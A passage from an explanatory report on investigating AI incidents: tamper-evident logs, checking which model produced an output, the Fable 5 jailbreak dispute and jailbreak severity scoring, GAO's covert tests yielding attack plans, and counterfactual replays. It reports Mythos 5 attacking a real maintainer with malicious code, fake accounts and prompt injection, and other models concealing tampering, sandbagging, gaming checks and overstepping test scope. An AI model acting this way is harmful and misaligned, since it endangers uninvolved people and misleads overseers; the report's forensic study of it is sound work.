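| Database's reply: ROWS DELETED | 130 | 452 × 7 + 130 = 3,294 | 294 |

That evening, the software company automatically sends the last fingerprint, 294, to the wholesaler. A week later, an employee who wants to blame the clerk changes TEST to LIVE in the first entry. The letter total falls to 166, which no longer matches the stored fingerprint of 182. The employee can hide this by recalculating the whole chain, which becomes 166, 340 and 510. But the edit is still obvious because the wholesaler's copy of the last fingerprint is 294, not 510.

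The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the company holds a recent fingerprint. If the company has the only copy, it can rewrite everything and produce a chain that looks perfect. It can also cut off any entries made after it last shared a fingerprint. (The toy function has a further weakness, since rearranging the letters leaves the total unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding a second text with the same fingerprint is meant to be practically impossible.)

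A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault in the logging software had recorded the clerk's request as CLEAR LIVE ORDERS from the start, the fingerprints that evening would have been 166, 340 and 510. The company would have sent 510 to the wholesaler, and every later check would have passed even though the record was false. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

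Some of the records investigators had from the July 2026 intrusion were falsified. One precaution against this is to have a separate component that the agent can't reach write the log. Another is to have several components keep their own logs, so that a false entry in one is likely to contradict the others.

### Checking a log against the victim's traces

The most useful contradictions come from records that another organisation made on its own machines. Suppose a developer's log shows that an agent requested a customer file from a company's server at 02:14:07 and reported receiving 40 megabytes. An investigator would check the company's server log for a request for the same file at about that time, and its network records for roughly 40 megabytes of outgoing data.

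The investigator first has to correct for differences between the two logs' clocks, using an event that appears in both. Matching times alone prove little on a busy server, which may handle thousands of requests a second. A match on an unusual file name, a stolen password or a distinctive error in a command is much stronger evidence, because it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

If an event appears only in the developer's log, the model may have falsely reported success, as Claude sometimes did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The victim may also have failed to log the event, or the attacker may have erased the record. If an event appears only in the victim's log, the developer's records may be incomplete, or the attacker may have done that part by hand or with another company's model. Investigators therefore shouldn't treat every gap as concealment.

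The victim's records can be false too. An intruder who gains administrator rights on a server can usually edit its logs. Copies that the server sent immediately to a separate machine are therefore better evidence, and so are records held by an internet provider or cloud host whose systems the intruder never entered.

Two logs are independent evidence only if neither party adjusted its own after seeing the other's. Each side can guard against suspicion of this by giving the investigator a cryptographic hash of its log before seeing the other's. This takes a few seconds and does not reveal the log's contents.

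### Checking which model produced an output

An unaltered log may still list the wrong model. Customers often buy access through companies that host other people's models, and these companies can save money by running a smaller or compressed version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the original. If one of those 11 services caused harm, blaming the published model could be unfair to its developer.

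Substitution can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely words from appearing and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The model's name in the log would have been correct, even though the system wasn't working as that model should.

Giving the named model the same prompt is an unreliable way to check a disputed record, because the model often produces different text even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment, researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times through one model, with the random element switched off, and got 80 different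 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise generated from a number called the seed, and chooses the token with the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how much the noise matters. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise exactly, feed the logged text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the totals. Suppose the verifier finds that "delete" has the highest total, 9.1, but the log contains "archive". If the total for "archive" is 9.0, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1, but if it is 4.0, rounding is a very poor explanation for the gap of 5.1. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

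In the researchers' tests, the provider and verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, the method distinguished the proper model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999. This means that if the verifier took one sample from each model, the compressed model's sample would look more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000. The AUC doesn't measure the rate of false accusations, which depends on where the verifier sets the threshold.

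Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, when the honest runs came from two different types of chip, the method had difficulty detecting a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1. An investigator would therefore want to know the hardware as well as the model version, settings and seed. Ezell and colleagues had already recommended reporting the version and seed.

Verifiers also need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can get one for an openly released model, but for Claude or GPT, only the developer and people it gives access to can run this check. The check also doesn't test whether the logged prompt is genuine, so someone could forge a prompt, run the real model on it, and get an output that passes.

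A related method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect the same 4-bit compression with only two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could write any text, run the model over it and save the resulting calculations, which would match perfectly even though the model had never generated the text.

Cryptographic proofs offer a stronger guarantee, because a verifier can confirm a calculation without repeating it or seeing the model's weights. But producing them is still very slow. Based on published timings, one system tested on a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days to produce the proofs for a 2,000-token answer, plus about 23 days of preparatory work.

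*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random selection of the model's layers. Its test on a model with 70 billion parameters used three samples, which gave a 1.86% chance of detecting a single fabricated part. If a company cheated in the same way every time, a hundred independent audits would have about an 85% chance of catching it. In a dispute over one answer, a single audit with three samples would almost certainly miss a single fabricated part.

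A company that controls the random draw might also be able to redraw until the sample misses the fabricated part of its record. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, each new draw took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, without running the model again. To prevent such redrawing, the random choice has to come from outside the company, after the company has committed to one version of the record.

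## Whether a reported jailbreak can be reproduced and graded

An authentic log can show that a model answered a request its safeguards should have blocked, but not how often the same prompt would work or whether the answer gave an attacker anything new. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, both sides accepted that someone had got past a safeguard but disagreed about how much that mattered.

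### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with its strongest safeguards to date. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

The two sides agree on the main dates but not on what passed between them.

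| Date (2026) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both sides |
| By 12 June | Amazon researchers find a bypass, and the government learns of it | Anthropic; the officials' public account mentions only a "trusted partner" |
| By 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and its chief executive refuses | Officials |
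| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone | Both sides |
| 12 June | The government has so far offered only verbal evidence | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Both sides |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is unlikely to have invented the complaint, since it has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but it has not publicly confirmed its role. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report in which a person close to the White House said that Amazon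 had flagged the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

The officials' version comes mainly from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar. He wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei declined. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on 14 June a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

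Anthropic gave a different account on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and it considered the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It called the order a misunderstanding. Neither this statement nor the longer account of 30 June mentions a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

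Both versions could be largely accurate. If officials described the flaw in conversation and Amodei thought it trivial, he may well have refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic could still fairly complain that nobody had shown it much evidence. Outsiders would need notes or recordings of the calls to know whether this is what happened.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic said it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

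The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the order, no test of the jailbreak could show whether the order was justified.

### What the tests settled

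Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It mainly tested the report's findings by giving the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

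This comparison is a sensible way to judge a jailbreak, because an attacker who can get the same answer from a weaker model gains nothing by jailbreaking a stronger one. On Anthropic's evidence, the particular outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous.

The comparison is less informative about the technique, because the reported vulnerabilities were easy to find and a method that works on easy targets might also work on hard ones. To check, someone would have to use the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test. This is probably the most important gap in the public evidence, because Sacks was much more worried about a route to Mythos's abilities than about a few old bugs.

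The word "could" also covers both a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts and one that finds it every time. A fair comparison would give each model the same files, hints and number of tries, and the grader wouldn't know which model had written each answer. Anthropic published none of these details.

Part of the disagreement was about what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to let through only requests that looked very clearly safe, which meant blocking many that were probably harmless. It calls these probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and says that Amazon's technique only got requests in that margin past the classifiers. On this view, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but had not obtained anything it was meant to protect.

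The exploit code fits this account less well. In July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. Fixing simple flaws counts as benign, and finding flaws that other models can already find counts as low risk. But exploit development is in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should refuse, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's example may have been trivial, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but it seems to be the type of output the classifiers should have caught. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement on the day of the order.

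Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Both of these results come from Anthropic. The company also says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, CAISI's view supports Anthropic, especially since it covers the safeguards in place in June. But safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious flaw, and neither CAISI nor Amazon seems to have published its own findings.

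The tests could not settle whether a narrow bypass justified the order. Anthropic argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Sacks replied that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

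Officials could add that they had to decide before anyone had finished the tests, when the model had been public for three days. A short suspension does much less harm than a real leak of Mythos's abilities. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, though it would be stronger if the government had put its concern in writing.

The decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right either. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work on standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious activity it found. The new classifier was also ready by then. The government would have had reason to lift the order whether the flaw had been serious and was now fixed, or had never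 been serious.

### How many tries a claim needs

It takes a surprising number of tests to support a claim that a safeguard blocks a technique "over 99%" of the time.

Suppose that a technique really succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99, and the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough failures in a row that a technique with a 1% success rate would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time:

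0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

After 298 tries, the left side is still very slightly above the limit (0.0500 to four decimal places). After 299, it falls below the limit, to 0.0495, so the tester needs 299 tries without a success.

| Tries, all unsuccessful | Success rate the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 30 | 9.5% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

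If one try succeeds, the tester needs 473 tries in total to make the same claim. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not enough to help an attacker. If those cases count as successes, 299 tries would not have been enough. Anthropic can easily run thousands of automated tries and may have done so, but it didn't publish the number.

The calculation also assumes that the tries resemble what attackers will do. Repeating one prompt three hundred times gives little evidence about a reworded version. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic reported that none of them, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but nobody can turn those hours into a probability, because a future attacker may think of something the testers didn't.

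A 1% success rate can still matter, because someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

A small number of tests can also miss a real jailbreak. If a reported jailbreak works on average once in 50 tries and the developer tests it 20 times, the developer has a 67% chance of never seeing it work. A developer's statement that it could not reproduce a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also says how many times it tried.

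### Why outsiders often can't repeat the test

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a tester has to compare rates instead of single replies. The model and its safeguards may also have changed since the report. For example, anyone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable 5 today is testing the new classifier. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can test the version from June, and only if the company kept a copy.

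When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A tester who overlooks the notice could grade Opus 4.8's response as Fable 5's.

The prompt is usually secret. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and many researchers have signed agreements not to share it even after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants can't disclose their findings without the company's consent, and it is unclear whether they may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

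Other developers may not respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of the government's pressure over Fable 5, since its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed.

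Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for at least 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. It says this requirement hurts its relations with customers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

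An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
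| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

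Anthropic uses a hypothetical about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain affects severity. Someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would be CJS-0. A severity score therefore needs a date, and anyone judging an old incident has to know which tools existed at the time.

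The rule on capability gain would also decide the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique would be CJS-0, and assessors wouldn't score its breadth. But they would want to know the breadth of a method so far tried only on easy targets. Their power to raise a score might cover such a case, although the draft doesn't say whether they can use it after scoring has stopped.

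A subtler problem is that the baseline includes other companies' models. If one developer's safeguards are weak, attackers can already get dangerous help from its model, so a jailbreak of any other model adds less. This correctly measures the extra harm from one jailbreak, but every developer could cite the others' weak safeguards, and a weakness they all share could score zero at each of them.

Who grades a jailbreak also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other kinds of catastrophic risk. But they object to the usual practice of companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer that boasts about how its models hold up in outside tests has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many developers, has found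 that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are.

A published scale makes this harder to hide, because an outside expert can apply the same criteria and compare results. The rule against lowering a provisional score also helps a little. Neither helps much if only the developer scores the capability gain. Scoring it usually requires access to the model and the prompt.

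Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and having companies publish how often they overrule these experts. In the longer run, they want a separate organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to take part.

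Agreement on a score would not settle all of the Fable 5 dispute. For most levels, the draft does not commit Anthropic to anything, and in its earlier outline the company promised immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class. Neither document specifies the level at which a government should take a model off the market.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, ran its own tests of whether popular chatbots would help someone plan an attack. It has no stake in any of these companies and didn't tell the developers about the tests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

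GAO chose the four most used platforms, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past their safeguards, and each produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, adds that GAO had decided in advance to stop after 24 working hours if a platform produced nothing feasible.

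The investigators then checked whether the plans would work by doing their own research and surveillance and consulting experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They could not safely verify every step. This is still a much better check than judging whether an answer looks dangerous, because a chatbot can produce a plan that sounds convincing but would fail.

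GAO tested each platform only once. One success proves that a failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. At 95% confidence, a single success in a single test rules out only success rates below 5%. If we treat the four platforms as the same kind of system, four successes out of four rule out rates below about 47%, so GAO probably wasn't just lucky.

The tests can't show which platform is safest, because GAO gave the platforms different scenarios and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models in its reply. Anthropic is right that this evidence doesn't support a ranking, but GAO's main finding doesn't depend on one.

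One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. By that count, over 99% of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO still obtained a plan that it considered viable. A plan can be spread over many messages, most of them innocuous, so the share of acceptable responses may be a very poor measure of whether a whole conversation was safe. The same caution applies to any claim that a classifier blocks 99% of attempts.

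GAO and Anthropic's CJS severity scale also measure danger differently. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but was concerned that the platforms had assembled it into a plan within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, but its highest scores for capability gain are for jailbreaks that help experts. An assessor who applied the same logic to the bomb plans might score them low, because an expert would learn little from them. But GAO's undercover accounts were meant to look like those of ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and the danger GAO describes comes largely from non-experts.

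GAO's outline of its method doesn't include a control group planning the same attacks with only a search engine. Such a group would have shown how much the chatbots added, much as Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did for Fable 5.

Outsiders can't repeat GAO's tests because GAO withheld the prompts and the details of the plans for safety reasons. It did share its findings with the companies when they asked. All four say they have improved their products since the spring. GAO could check this by rerunning the old prompts, but it would also need new ones, because a developer that has seen the findings may have fixed only the examples in them.

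## Whether the cause can be divided among user, model and operator

GAO got four chatbots to produce attack plans, but its tests could not show how much of this was due to its investigators' persistence and how much to weak safeguards. To separate contributions like these, an investigator has to change one of them and see whether the result changes. The usual possible causes are the user, the model and the operator (whoever set up and ran the system). The operator is often the provider, but in a safety test it may be the developer or an outside evaluator.

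### Changing one thing and running it again

In counterfactual testing, investigators restore a system to its state shortly before the harm, change one element and let it continue. The element might be the user's request, the system instructions, a document the model read or a safeguard setting. Because a model's output varies, they repeat each version many times and compare how often the harm recurs. If the harm becomes much rarer when an element is changed, that element contributed to it.

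Suppose that investigators do this for the wholesaler's deleted orders. The clerk's request was vague about which orders he meant, and the software company had left the test setup connected to the live database. The investigators run four versions 200 times each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Clerk's request | Test setup connected to | Runs that deleted live orders |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, as he typed it | Live database | 164 (82%) |
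| Precise | Live database | 6 (3%) |
| Vague, as he typed it | Dummy copy | 4 (2%) |
| Precise | Dummy copy | 2 (1%) |

Precise wording alone cuts the rate by 79 percentage points, so the software company could say that the clerk's wording explains nearly all of it. But connecting the setup to a dummy copy instead cuts it by 80 points, so the wholesaler could say the same about the connection. The two reductions add up to 159 points, almost twice the original rate of 82%. Each factor was necessary and neither was enough by itself, so it makes no sense to call the clerk "79% responsible".

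*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for investigating failed agents, makes the shares add up by using the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. Starting from the 1% in the last row, vague wording adds 1 percentage point if it comes first and 79 if it comes second, for an average of 40. The live connection adds 2 or 80, for an average of 41. Together they account for the 81-point rise from 1% to 82%. But the split is nearly even because the averaging rule always gives about half to each of two necessary factors, even if one is a loosely worded message and the other is a serious engineering blunder.

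The opposite pattern is easier to miss. If the vague request and a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice would each have been enough to cause the deletion, it would still happen with either one removed. Investigators who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause, so they would also have to remove both together.

Investigators can also vary only the parts of a system they have access to. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of the investment firm, the firm finds that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the harmful advice by itself, but it cannot vary the training data. The regulator, working with a substitute model, can't tell a fault in the original model from a fault in what the model read.

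### The attack on a real software maintainer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used counterfactual testing on an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026, during a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted the code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. In its written reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas".

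The test may have misled the model, which would put much of the blame on the operator. To check this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was live. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the reruns could not hurt anyone.

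When asked directly, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once about four statements had been added. Yet with all 16 statements added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89% at 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

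A mistaken belief about the maintainer doesn't explain the attack well, because correcting the model's claims about him did not change its actions. But the explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which suggests that clear limits from the operator can prevent most of this behaviour.

The model's arguments were also one-sided. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a CLAUDE.md file in his project as a sign that he was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file for their coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Simple confusion would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it because it helps to finish tasks, but they lacked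 the training information to test this.

They also varied the model, which made a large difference. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. It is harder to say how safe the best performers are, because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

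Anthropic noted that AISI, the operator, had deliberately given the model internet access, without which it could not have reached the maintainer. AISI's analysis leaves the security of the test to separate publications, so it covers the model's part in the incident far more thoroughly than AISI's own.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026 Anthropic described the three break-ins during its own hacking tests as closer to operational failures. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, and the models' reasoning had kept referring to a simulation. In September the company withdrew part of that explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

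In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

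Anthropic then added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. When one line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never took that route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

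A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This may help explain why AISI's statements had so little effect, since they were in a summary while the model kept working for up to 50 turns.

The other two models behaved differently under the same kind of configuration error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

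A test environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting, and the model went looking for it on the open internet. Anthropic reran the case with an instruction that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding the target gone. The lack of permission to stop seems to have been an important part of the cause in this case, and giving that permission is the operator's job. None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope, either.

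Most of these reruns start in the middle of a transcript, so the model may simply be continuing bad behaviour that it can see in its own earlier steps. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify the outputs and could not check them all by hand. Grading errors should distort comparisons between versions less than the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient would affect both versions.

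### Why a model did what it did

An investigator who has shown that the model contributed may still want to know whether it acted knowingly or by mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of inquiry, calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. The difference affects the remedy. A filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough to stop a confused agent from deleting monitoring code, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter.

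The researchers call this work model forensics. For their paper, *Model Incrimination*, they built six environments in which AI agents do something worrying for unclear reasons. They first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then tested those explanations by changing the environment. Aditya and Gerson used the same approach in *Why did my model do that?* on four environments, which supply the first four cases below. The last case comes from *Model Incrimination*.

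| Model and behaviour | What the researchers changed | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a company's role in surveillance, in 65% of runs | Removed the ethical concern: 35%. Removed several concerns together: about 3% | Several motives, with ethics the largest |
| DeepSeek R1 concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test, in 47% | Attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer: 7% | Consistency with its earlier copy |
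| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret number from a file instead of working it out, in 77% | Made the hints fully reliable: 8% | Mostly a response to a difficult task |
| DeepSeek R1 did badly on an arithmetic test on purpose, in 61% | Made clear what the user wanted: 4% | Confusion about the instructions, not self-preservation |
| Kimi K2 Thinking got round a code check instead of fixing the errors, in 13% | Reduced the number of errors: the rate fell steadily | Avoidance of effort |

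*Model Incrimination* also found that frontier models cheat strategically to score well on a task, while weaker models do not.

Nobody can observe a model's true motive directly, so the researchers rely on agreement between experiments that don't share the same weaknesses. DeepSeek R1's reasoning expressed doubt about notes from its earlier copy and from a developer at similar rates, 12% and 17%, which suggests that it didn't trust the copy's note much more. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier copy while the model was reasoning, concealment fell from 47% to 33%. Neither result would prove much alone, but both fit the explanation from consistency.

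The surveillance case shows why testing a single change can mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first barely affected how often Kimi K2.5 warned investors (65% against 59%). Once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons to warn them, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The reasons the model gave when asked to justify its edits were not a good guide either. They included investor protection in every case and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical concern had by far the largest effect.

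The researchers let Kimi K2 Thinking choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work, because it might try to hide its shortcut if it knew the user would object. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating, which is some evidence that it didn't know. The researchers are most cautious about this result, since the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

All of this requires an incident that investigators can replay. At a minimum, someone must have saved the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, investigators have to simulate any live websites the agent used that have since changed.

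### Finding the failure in a team of agents

When several agents work together, investigators also have to find out which one went wrong and at what point. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When and asked AI models to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

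Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step at fault, partly because of how researchers score answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an answer that picks the wrong step still counts as naming the right agent if the same agent acted at both that step and the correct one.

Methods have improved since 2025, but the gap between agent accuracy and step accuracy remains. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that traces how an early error spreads through later steps. It had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared on both halves of the dataset, but every method's step accuracy was still markedly lower than its agent accuracy.

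The correct answers are more certain in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed because of it. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Real incidents are often messier, because several things may have gone wrong before anyone noticed. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this benchmark, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

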